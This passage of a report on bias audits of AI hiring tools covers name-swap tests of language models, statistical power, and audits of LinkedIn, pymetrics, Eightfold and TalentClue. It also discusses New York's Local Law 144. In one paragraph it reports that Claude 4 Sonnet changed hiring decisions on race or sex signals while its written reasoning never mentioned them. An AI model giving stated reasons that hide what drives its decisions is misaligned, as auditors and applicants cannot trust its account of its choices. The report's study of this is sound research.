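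The researchers then added the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small 24B's gap went from 2 to 11 percentage points in favor of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Women also gained, though usually by less.

The gaps favoring Black applicants and women remained about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, so that language probably doesn't explain them. Details from General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps favoring these groups. The cause is unclear.

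The gap in the three commercial models disappeared when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer, but returned when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Asking for reasoning doesn't reliably help in other tests either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested anonymized resumes, reports that asking for explanations tended to increase bias.

Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic signal changed, and none of its written reasoning mentioned race or sex.

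Open-weight models also favored applicants affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. A college signals prestige and region as well as race, so Karvonen and Marks tried altering the models internally. Using a separate set of invented scenarios, they found the direction in each model's activations (its internal numbers) that distinguished Black from White people. They then moved each activation v to a neutral midpoint along that direction:

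v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. This edit reduced most of the gaps to under 2.5 points. Because the direction came from different data, the result suggests that race explains much of the preference for the two colleges.

Other researchers have found much less sensitivity to context. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* reports that the gaps in Gaebler and colleagues' audit persisted when the prompt and the school district changed. Both findings can be right, since a gap that stays the same across a few rewordings might still change with another employer's prompt.

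Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a prompt effect that didn't exist. In an extra test with reworded instructions, one version appeared to lower ratings for Black names by 0.32 points on a five-point scale. The schedule for that test had accidentally put Black names on weaker applications, an imbalance that name-swap experiments are designed to prevent. Those applications averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for the applications with White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications under both wordings, the effect was −0.01.

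### Tests too weak to find anything

An audit that finds no bias is informative only if it could have detected bias if it existed. A positive control checks this by including a difference that the test should detect.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three models, first confirmed that the models could distinguish real differences in candidate quality. It then tried to provoke bias by weakening the candidates, relaxing the prompt and adding language about cultural fit. Racial and gender bias remained very small. The models favored candidates who seemed more experienced, but most of that preference came from how the resumes were built. The open-weight model's responses also changed with a few explicit signals of minority status.

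These attempts to provoke bias make the result more convincing than a single null result would be, but they don't rule out the much larger context effects that Karvonen and Marks found with other models and prompts. The control shows that the models used the content of the resumes, but a test that detects a large difference in qualifications can still miss a small effect of a name.

Some tests can't detect even a difference in qualifications. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's resume, and MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. When they asked the same model to shortlist or reject the candidate, it shortlisted every version every time. A yes-or-no audit using this resume would find no name bias, but it would also find no effect from removing required qualifications.

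The same problem may affect Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no test. It put the racial gap in shortlisting between −0.5 and +0.2 percentage points, a far narrower range than about 600 independent decisions per group would allow, probably because most of the 12 underlying resumes received the same answer under nearly every name. If so, few were close enough to the cutoff for a name to change the answer.

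Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a bias of a given size. Suppose a tool advances 25% of White applicants and 23% of Black applicants, roughly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large employers. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, an audit with unpaired applicants needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

in each group, where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Here n is about 7,100. With 500 applicants per group, the audit would detect the gap only about 11% of the time. Pairing otherwise identical applicants, as Gao and colleagues did, can reduce the number needed.

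The smallest effect an audit can reliably detect is about 2.8 (1.96 + 0.84) times its standard error. In Vohra and Ravikiran's first ranking test for hiring, the standard error was 0.090 positions, so the test could reliably detect only effects of about 0.25 positions or more. The benchmark on charitable aid had reported a gap of 0.067.

To narrow this down, the researchers added 12,000 ranked applications and ran an equivalence test. An ordinary test checks whether an effect differs from zero, while an equivalence test checks whether it is smaller than a stated margin. The new data ruled out a penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions, which is within the margin of 0.067. The tests for lending and triage were still too weak to rule out a gap of that size. The researchers disclose that they decided to add the applications after seeing the first result.

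Vohra and Ravikiran also planted biases of known size in the triage rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted bias of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For planted biases of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, neither distinguishable from zero. Planting a bias is a more relevant control than planting a difference in qualifications, and the results show that the analysis was least reliable at the sizes in dispute.

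An audit that runs many tests can also raise false alarms. If an auditor runs 36 independent tests on a perfectly fair model at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95³⁶, or about 84%. Vohra and Ravikiran had 36 planned comparisons, so they used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position k with 0.05 × k/36. For only one result to count as significant, its p-value must therefore be below about 0.0014.

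None of the 36 passed. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04, which would be significant on its own. The advantage appeared in four of the five models, so a small real preference is plausible, and Vohra and Ravikiran describe the difference as below the threshold rather than zero.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real bias easier to miss because it sets a stricter threshold for statistical significance. A vendor that wanted an audit to find no bias could add dozens of irrelevant comparisons until no difference was significant. Auditors can best prevent this by naming their main test before collecting data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did.

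### Fair results from inaccurate models

An audit that measures only fairness can approve a useless tool. Castleman and colleagues also measured accuracy, using the pairs in which one applicant had one, two or three more relevant qualifications than the other. The table gives ranges because Claude wrote half of the resume variants and Gemini wrote the other half. The last column shows how often the models correctly abstained when two applicants for software engineering jobs were equally qualified.

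| Model | Correct, one qualification apart | Correct, two apart | Correct, three apart | Abstained on equal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% | 90% |
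| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% | 96% |

The last column can make a model look fair even when it often fails to choose the better applicant. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of equal pairs, but when only one qualification separated the applicants, it chose the better one at most half the time. Almost all of its errors were abstentions. A model that always declared a tie would get a perfect score on equal pairs and never identify a better candidate. By contrast, about two-thirds of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were choices of the weaker applicant.

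Accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness either. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model, but it still selected demographic groups at unequal rates when it had to choose between equally qualified candidates. Across the models, White men generally had the lowest selection rates, though GPT-5 showed negligible differences between groups.

These scores are probably optimistic. When Castleman and colleagues adapted real software engineers' resumes from Reddit, accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points. Rewording the prompt by hand lowered it by only 6 points on average, but one model changed much more. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy dropped from 96% to 69% on software engineering pairs, while its abstentions on equal pairs rose from 37% to 89%. Depending on the prompt, an auditor could conclude that the model is accurate but often chooses arbitrarily between equal candidates, or that it is cautious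 but often fails to pick the better one.

The wording of the resume also matters. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways: the original bullet points, a wordier version, paragraphs, AI-polished prose, and the jumbled layout that a parser can produce. An automatic check discarded five of the 510 resumes because the rewriting had changed the evidence of the candidates' qualifications.

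The models scored each resume separately, so their order could not affect the results. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of pairs, but 29.6% of its comparisons changed when the presentation changed. For Mistral-7B, the figures were 64.4% and 41.4%. Chen and Xiao examined one model more closely and found that jumbled layouts changed 47.2% of its comparisons and AI polishing changed 40.4%.

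Not every change was a serious error. A fifth of the comparisons were between candidates at the same level of competence, and a move from a tie to a one-point lead counted as a change. Some changes also corrected a wrong ranking. The models were small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so current commercial models may be more stable. A stable method can still be inaccurate, however. A simple word-matching method changed only 4% of its comparisons but was right less than half the time.

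A screening tool that is sensitive to how a resume is presented can produce unequal outcomes that a name-swap experiment won't detect. If applicants from one group can more often afford professional help with their resumes, a tool that scores polished resumes higher will favor that group even if names have no effect on its scores.

### What to check in an audit

Average scores can conceal effects at the extremes, a concern that *Bias in the Tails* (2026) raises about resume summaries written by language models. This matters because a tool's cutoff determines who gets seen. Cutoffs also don't transfer between models. When Roy and colleagues looked for the score that best matched each model's own decision to shortlist, it ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. An audit should therefore use the cutoff the employer will use, along with these other checks:

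| Check | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| Balanced order | Results for every pair in both orders, and how often the first-listed applicant won |
| Tie option | Results with and without ties, plus placebo pairs from the same group |
| Several prompts | Separate results for each prompt, including the employer's own with its company details |
| Positive control | Whether the test detected a planted bias, and the smallest bias it could reliably detect |
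| Real cutoff | Selection rates at the employer's cutoff, with enough applicants close to it |
| Accuracy | How often the tool chose an applicant known to be better, and whether its errors differed by group |

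## Outside and cooperative audits of hiring products in use

Researchers who test a model on invented applicants know how good each applicant is, because they wrote the resumes. An auditor of a product in use is dealing with real applicants, and usually can't tell whether the person ranked 40th should have been third. Many applicants never state their sex or race, so the auditor must guess from names or work with incomplete records. The vendor also has a commercial interest in the result and controls much of the evidence. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that the algorithms are typically proprietary and that the data behind them include private information about employees.

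What an audit can find depends on who conducts it:

| Auditor | Usually sees | Usually doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider without permission | Rankings or scores that any customer could see | Code, applicants' sex and race, who was hired |
| Outsider working with the vendor | Code and some data | Anything the two sides agreed to leave out |
| Company that runs the search platform | The model and every search, with the power to run live tests | What employers do with the candidates they find |
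| Agency or employer using a vendor's product | Its own applicants and shortlists | How the product matches and ranks people |
| Vendor | The model, its scores and some hiring outcomes | Little, but it profits from a good result |

### Searching for candidates as a recruiter would

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender on Rank in Resume Search Engines*, audited the tools that Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder offered to recruiters. They searched for 35 job titles, from bartender to software engineer, in 20 US cities and recorded the order in which candidates appeared. They inferred each candidate's gender from the first name and expressed it as a probability.

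Chen and colleagues compared candidates with similar visible qualifications, including experience, education, permission to work and willingness to relocate, because comparing men's and women's average ranks would have mixed any bias with differences in experience. They also measured how many keywords in a candidate's job title and list of skills matched the search. *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of algorithm audits (Bandy, 2021), reports that men ranked slightly higher than women with equivalent features.

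This method controls only for what a recruiter can see. A search engine might favor people who logged in recently, and if men log in more often, they would rank higher even if the engine did not use gender. The controls can also hide bias. If past employers gave women lower job titles for the same work, comparing men and women with the same title removes that disadvantage from the estimate.

*Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation* (2019) reanalyzed 412 of the longer lists from one of the three engines, taking into account that recruiters pay most attention to the top results. Most of the lists could pass as fair, but women were underrepresented more often than men. CareerBuilder and Monster have since merged and filed for bankruptcy, so these results mainly describe the search engines of the late 2010s.

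### Testing whether a score is stable

An outsider who can't judge applicants' qualifications can still check whether a product gives the same person the same score twice. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) ran this check on Humantic AI and Crystal, which infer personality traits from a resume or a LinkedIn profile. They recruited 94 graduate students in technical fields and spent about $3,000 on subscriptions.

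They ranked the students on each trait under two conditions and calculated the correlation between the rankings. They treated a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

| Product | Comparison | Correlation, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|
| Crystal | Same resume as a PDF and as plain text | 0.82–0.92 |
| Crystal | Resume and LinkedIn profile | 0.23–0.53 |
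| Humantic AI | Same resume as a PDF and as a Word file | 0.98–1.00 |
| Humantic AI | Same resume with and without a link to LinkedIn | 0.08–0.69 |
| Humantic AI | Same resume 31 days apart | 0.96–1.00 |

Crystal's resume and LinkedIn scores correlated least for a trait called Dominance. If scores follow a bell curve and an employer selects the top tenth on that trait, only about 19% of the people selected from their resumes would also be selected from their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 10% by chance.

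When a resume contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI appeared to score the LinkedIn profile instead of the resume. It also stored which email address had appeared with each profile. In one case it linked a participant's profile to the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference, so that person could later have received the participant's score.

Unstable scores don't necessarily show bias against a group, since the errors may affect men and women equally. Rhea and colleagues had too few participants to compare groups reliably, and they didn't test the products' job-match scores or any hiring outcomes.

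Humantic AI noticed the audit a week after it began and offered to collaborate. Rhea and colleagues declined, to avoid a conflict of interest, and gave up a chance to see the model and its data. They had no reason to think the company changed its product in response, but couldn't rule it out.

### The pymetrics audit

Christo Wilson, one of the researchers on the search-engine audit, had already tried the cooperative approach. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Northeastern University team audited the startup pymetrics with the company's help. Pymetrics assesses applicants using twelve short games, not resumes. A model compares their play with that of 50 to 100 of the employer's best performers.

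The model learns what separates those employees from a general pool of past players, so it could learn to favor groups that are already common in the workforce. As a safeguard, pymetrics tested each model on a separate sample, typically of more than 10,000 people who had stated their sex and race. It said that it released a model only if every group's impact ratio was at least 0.8.

The auditors checked whether the code did what pymetrics said. They received the programs from seven client projects, one of them with its full data, and found that:

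- The code calculated the impact ratios correctly, and the models didn't use sex or race as inputs.
- Manipulated training data never got a biased model past the test.
- No software prevented an employee from skipping the test and releasing a model anyway. To guard against this, pymetrics used a checklist of over 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist.
- Some groups had more missing game data than others, but filling the gaps in different ways made no substantial difference to the impact ratios.

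Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics passed, subject to the limits of the audit. The company's test covered cutoffs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, and the model that the auditors examined most closely passed up to the 80th. Applicants to an employer that interviews only the top 5% can take little reassurance from these results.

Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, paid before the company learned the results, and the auditors published the contract and budget. They kept the right to report bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the paper says they neither wrote nor altered the audit's methods or results.

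The agreed scope was narrow. The auditors would not question the four-fifths rule or examine groups defined by both race and sex, such as Black women. They also did not assess whether the games predict job performance or how the models treated real applicants after release, and they did not examine models customized for particular clients.

*We're using AI more and more for hiring* (Engler, 2021) examined early published audits of hiring algorithms and the incentives behind them, and concluded that auditing alone will not produce accountability. Rhea and colleagues criticize hiring auditors for letting the law define what they examine, which can leave important risks undetected. That criticism applies to the pymetrics audit, which the company could have passed even if its games had nothing to do with the job. The audit is good evidence for the narrower claim that the company tested its models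 as it said it did. Harver, another hiring-software company, bought pymetrics in 2022, and an audit of code from 2020 can't show how the current products behave.

### LinkedIn's re-ranking of search results

The company that runs a product can change it and measure what happens. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe how LinkedIn, their employer, did this with the search tool it sells to recruiters. For each search, LinkedIn calculates the share p of men and of women among all the candidates who match. It then reorders the list so that the number n of each sex in the top k places satisfies

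⌊p × k⌋ ≤ n ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

where the brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. The procedure fills one place at a time. If either sex is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that sex's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest scorer from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

Suppose 40% of the matching candidates are women, the five highest scorers are men, and the next two are women. The minimum number of women in the top two is 0.8 rounded down, or zero, so the two highest-scoring men take the first two places. The minimum in the top three is one, so the highest-scoring woman comes third. The third man is fourth and the second woman is fifth. The top five has three men and two women instead of five men.

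LinkedIn put this step last because other rules can change the list after the model has scored it. One such rule removes people who already work for the recruiter's company.

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn gave the reordered lists to a random half of several hundred thousand recruiters. Results were representative in 95% of that half's searches and 33% of the other half's. LinkedIn also measured skew, the natural logarithm of a group's share of the top places divided by its share of all matching candidates. In the top 100, the average skew for whichever sex was worse off went from −0.259 to −0.011, or from about 77% of its proportional share to 99%. The numbers of messages recruiters sent and positive replies they received didn't change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all recruiters.

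Because LinkedIn assigned recruiters at random, the test shows convincingly that the procedure changed the lists. It doesn't show that women got more messages or jobs. *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020) notes that LinkedIn evaluated business metrics but not whether outcomes became more equal. The procedure also doesn't change the pool of matching candidates, so if a recruiter's filters exclude most qualified women, the reordered list will reproduce women's small share of that pool.

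### An outside check on LinkedIn in 2025

In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) tested the same search tool without LinkedIn's permission. Getting the full product requires an established company and a meeting with a LinkedIn representative, so they used a $170-a-month version that hides people too distant from the user's own network. They ran 78 searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025, repeated many of them over several days, and collected data on about 26,000 candidates.

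They inferred gender from first names, and the results matched 95% of 5,700 labels they assigned by hand. Automated labels for four racial groups matched human labels only 65.5% of the time, so the main analysis covers gender.

Women had less than their proportional share of the top 25 places in nearly every search where the researchers could retrieve most of the list. In the 12 searches with almost no hidden candidates, the skew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's reported −0.011 at every cutoff tested up to the top 100. Labeling errors could explain part of the skew, because it is always calculated for whichever sex is worse off and so can't be positive. But random errors wouldn't consistently make women the worse-off group.

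A shortfall remained after Behzad and colleagues allowed for rounding to whole places, although the 2019 procedure should have left almost none. LinkedIn may have changed the procedure, it may classify some people's gender differently, or the cheaper product may work differently. Behzad and colleagues think LinkedIn probably still adjusts for gender, because the imbalance mostly disappeared by about 75 to 100 places down the list. This is weak evidence because some of the lists had fewer than 200 people, and women's share of the places so far must approach their share of the whole list near its end, whatever the ranking.

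Women also dropped out of the results faster. When the researchers repeated a search on later days, the share of women who had disappeared from the top 25 or 50 results was about 7 percentage points higher than the share of men.

### Eightfold's comparison with chat models

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares the Match Score from Eightfold, which sells hiring software, with nine general-purpose chat models. Four Eightfold employees ran the comparison, and the company chose the data, the prompt and the cutoff. Eightfold had an interest in the outcome because an employer that uses a chat model directly may not need its product.

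The data were roughly 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. Eightfold's software removed names and other personal details before the resumes went to any model. Accuracy is the chance that a model scores a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, where success means reaching a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. Each impact ratio is the lowest for any group.

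| Model | Accuracy | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.919 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Match Score did best on everything except equal rates between the sexes, where GPT-4o and one other chat model came closer. Some of its lead in accuracy is unsurprising, because Eightfold had trained it on hiring data and gave the chat models only a prompt. The lead may also be partly circular. If recruiters saw the Match Score before deciding whom to interview, the score helped produce the outcomes it then predicted. Anzenberg and colleagues don't list this among the study's limitations.

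The cutoff makes all the models look fairer than they would with a real shortlist, which is usually much shorter. Anyone at or above a model's median score counted as selected, and because of ties, Match Score selected well over half of the candidates. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in every group, keeping only the top 10% would lower Match Score's ratio for sex from 0.93 to about 0.82. Its ratio for race and sex combined would fall from 0.91 to about 0.72, below the four-fifths threshold. The chat models' low ratios would fall even further.

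Anzenberg and colleagues attribute the racial gaps to bias in the chat models, but they didn't compare selection rates among equally qualified candidates. The models weren't given names, and candidates from different groups may have applied for different jobs.

### A public agency's shortlists

In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited a product through the records of an organization that uses it. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, uses software called TalentClue to find candidates for employers. An agency analyst chooses keywords and filters, reviews the profiles the software returns, and sends the employer a shortlist. The records cover about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from 2017 to 2022.

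Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The shortlists were less even:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| €15,000–24,000 a year | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 a year | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |

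Jobs paying under €15,000 showed no significant gap. The overall gap between men and women shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while shortlisting rates fell by about half for everyone. The results of an audit in either year would therefore have been inaccurate for the other.

The records contain no information about skills or experience, so the women and men in these comparisons may not have been equally qualified. About 24% of the records don't give a gender. The apparent equality in hiring is also uncertain, because the agency doesn't systematically track what happens after it sends a shortlist.

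Galdón-Clavell couldn't determine whether the software or the analysts caused the gaps. TalentClue's vendor didn't disclose how the software ranks people, even to Barcelona Activa, and nobody recorded which keywords the analysts used. The software lets analysts filter by sex and age, but the agency kept no record of when they did. No one aged 55 or over appears in the data, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's labor force. Search filters, low registration or a decision to remove those records from the dataset could explain this.

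### Why a test of the model doesn't settle how the product behaves

A product can neutralize a bias in its model. If it removes names before scoring, as Eightfold's does, the model's preference for certain names has no effect. LinkedIn made many more of its searches representative by adding a step after scoring, without replacing the model.

A product can also introduce bias that its model doesn't have. If an analyst in Barcelona filtered a search by sex, the shortlist would contain only men or only women, even if the software ranked both evenly. Small gaps at successive steps can add up too. If women's impact ratio is 0.9 at each of three steps (the search results, the analyst's review and the employer's choice of whom to interview), each step satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73, which is below the rule's threshold of 0.8.

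The most direct solution is to run name-swap experiments on the complete product. Behzad and colleagues tried to create fake candidates on LinkedIn, but its spam detection and identity checks interfered. They also had ethical concerns about placing fake people in real searches. They propose that LinkedIn provide test accounts that only auditors can find.

Even then, the result would apply only to the settings tested. Clients of pymetrics could choose their own cutoffs, and one of the seven projects that Wilson and colleagues received came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test.

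## New York City's required bias audits

*Local Law 144 of 2021* (City of New York, 2021) bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published the results. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that no other jurisdiction in the world had previously required bias audits of commercial algorithms.

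### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. DCWP's final rule, from 2023, narrows the second condition. Software meets it only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore covers an employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight and two other factors 30% each, but not one that uses the same software and gives the score and work experience equal weight.

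The computer must also choose at least some of the inputs or their weights, so the law doesn't cover a keyword filter that a recruiter writes by hand. The city's published guidance also exempts tools that search for people who haven't applied, whether by scanning a resume bank or inviting applications. Amazon's abandoned tool would not have needed an audit to crawl the web for promising engineers, and LinkedIn's recruiter search doesn't need one either.

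Auditors have to compare results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require comparisons by age, disability or pregnancy, so an audit that met every requirement could have missed GPT-4's low rankings of CVs that mentioned autism or deafness.

### Who audits and what employers publish

The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP doesn't approve or license auditors. A vendor may commission an audit of its own product, but the employer remains responsible for ensuring the audit is done.

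The employer's careers page must show the date of the audit, the source of the data, and the date the employer began using the tool. It must also show the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the impact ratio for each group, as well as how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. Applicants who live in the city must get at least ten business days' notice that the employer will use a tool. They can ask for an alternative process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

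The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can publish that result and keep using the tool under this law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Employers can be fined for failing to audit, publish or give notice. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

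### The two formulas

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into categories, the auditor calculates the usual impact ratio from the groups' selection rates. In the city's example, a tool advances 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's ratio is 0.98. Of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women in the example, 7 advance. Their ratio is 0.79 compared with White men, the most selected group, but it would have been 0.90 if one more had advanced. An auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but small groups often get no result.

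Many tools give every applicant a score and leave the cutoff to the employer. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all applicants and calculates

scoring rate = number in the group who score above the median / number in the group

impact ratio = group's scoring rate / highest scoring rate of any group

The median is a convenient choice when employers use different cutoffs, but few employers advance half of their applicants. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, half of each group could score above the median even though 75 of the top 100 applicants, whom the employer interviews, are men.

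| Cutoff | Men above it | Women above it | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, as in the audit | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Top 100, as in the employer's decision | 75 (7.5%) | 25 (2.5%) | 0.33 |

The employer can truthfully publish a ratio of 1.0 even though men are three times as likely to get an interview. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same midpoint, a spread about 36% wider for men is enough to produce this difference. The extra men at the bottom of the ranking balance the extra men at the top in the published ratio, but only those at the top affect who gets interviewed.

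*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores. Auditors could do this with the data they already have.

### What pooled data can hide

An audit normally has to be based on data from the tool's actual use, but the data can come from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. The employers don't need to be hiring for similar jobs.

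Suppose ten employers each use a tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Nine of them advance 200 men and 200 women each. The tenth advances 200 men and 100 women, for an impact ratio of 0.50. In the pooled data, 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,900 of 10,000 women advance, so all ten employers can post a ratio of 0.95.

Pooling can also create a gap that no single employer has. If one employer advances 10% of its 200 male and 800 female applicants, and another advances 50% of its 800 male and 200 female applicants, each has a ratio of 1.0. Together they advance 42% of men and 18% of women, a ratio of 0.43. The gap appears because most of the women applied to the more selective employer.

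Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted for tools from the vendor HireVue contained so many identical numbers that they probably shared some of the same analyses. The researchers also couldn't identify the job in 62% of all the audits.

An auditor can use test data if there is too little real data, and the city sets no standards for test data. About 16% of the published reports relied on test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so those scores don't show how the tool scores real people.

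### What the published audits show

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year searching for audits and found 116, in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, and none from comparing all men with all women. This is some evidence against large sex differences in these tools, but for scoring tools the ratios only compare how often each group scores above the median.

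Wright and colleagues had earlier examined 13 distinct reports and found that only nine of 386 ratios, about 2.3%, were below 0.8. The two results differ less than they appear to, because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. A full audit using the city's categories has 23 ratios. If each had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, independently of the others, about 42% of audits would have at least one below that level. Some low ratios will also come from very small groups.

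Missing data are a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their sex or race, and in several, most had not. The city doesn't let auditors infer sex or race, which avoids the errors of guessing race from names but leaves those applicants out of every ratio.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all x of the missing applicants belonged to it:

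s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Here n is the number of applicants known to be in the group and s is the number of them who advanced. The city's example has 250 people with missing information. If all of them were women, the women's selection rate could be from 555/1,431 (39%) to 805/1,431 (56%). Dividing by the men's rate of 48% gives an impact ratio between 0.81 and 1.17, instead of the reported 0.98. For the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, the same calculation gives a ratio between 0.05 and 1.84.

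By this method, 70% of the published ratios the researchers could recalculate might really be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing people won't all belong to one group. If they resemble the other applicants in sex and race, the figure is 28%. Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, which the law doesn't require.

### The case for the law

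Without the law, critics would probably not have 116 audits to examine. It requires employers to publish the number of applicants in each group as well as the ratios, so outsiders can check the arithmetic and judge whether a gap might be due to chance. Before 2023, researchers studying these products had to rely on vendors or collect their own data.

Supporters can also argue that the duties are clear enough to follow, because the rule gives the formulas and complete worked tables. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that its authors' auditing firm, Eticas, built to run the required tests. A vaguer duty to "prevent bias" would have been much harder to turn into a program.

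Auditors have still interpreted the formulas differently. An impact ratio calculated according to the rule can't exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected had at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

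### How many employers comply

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 a notice about their use of a tool. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell students, so it is less representative of retail or warehouse jobs.

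The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use a tool, might use one that falls outside the law's definition, or might have posted the report somewhere the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance," in which outsiders can count only the employers that comply. When they asked employers directly, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

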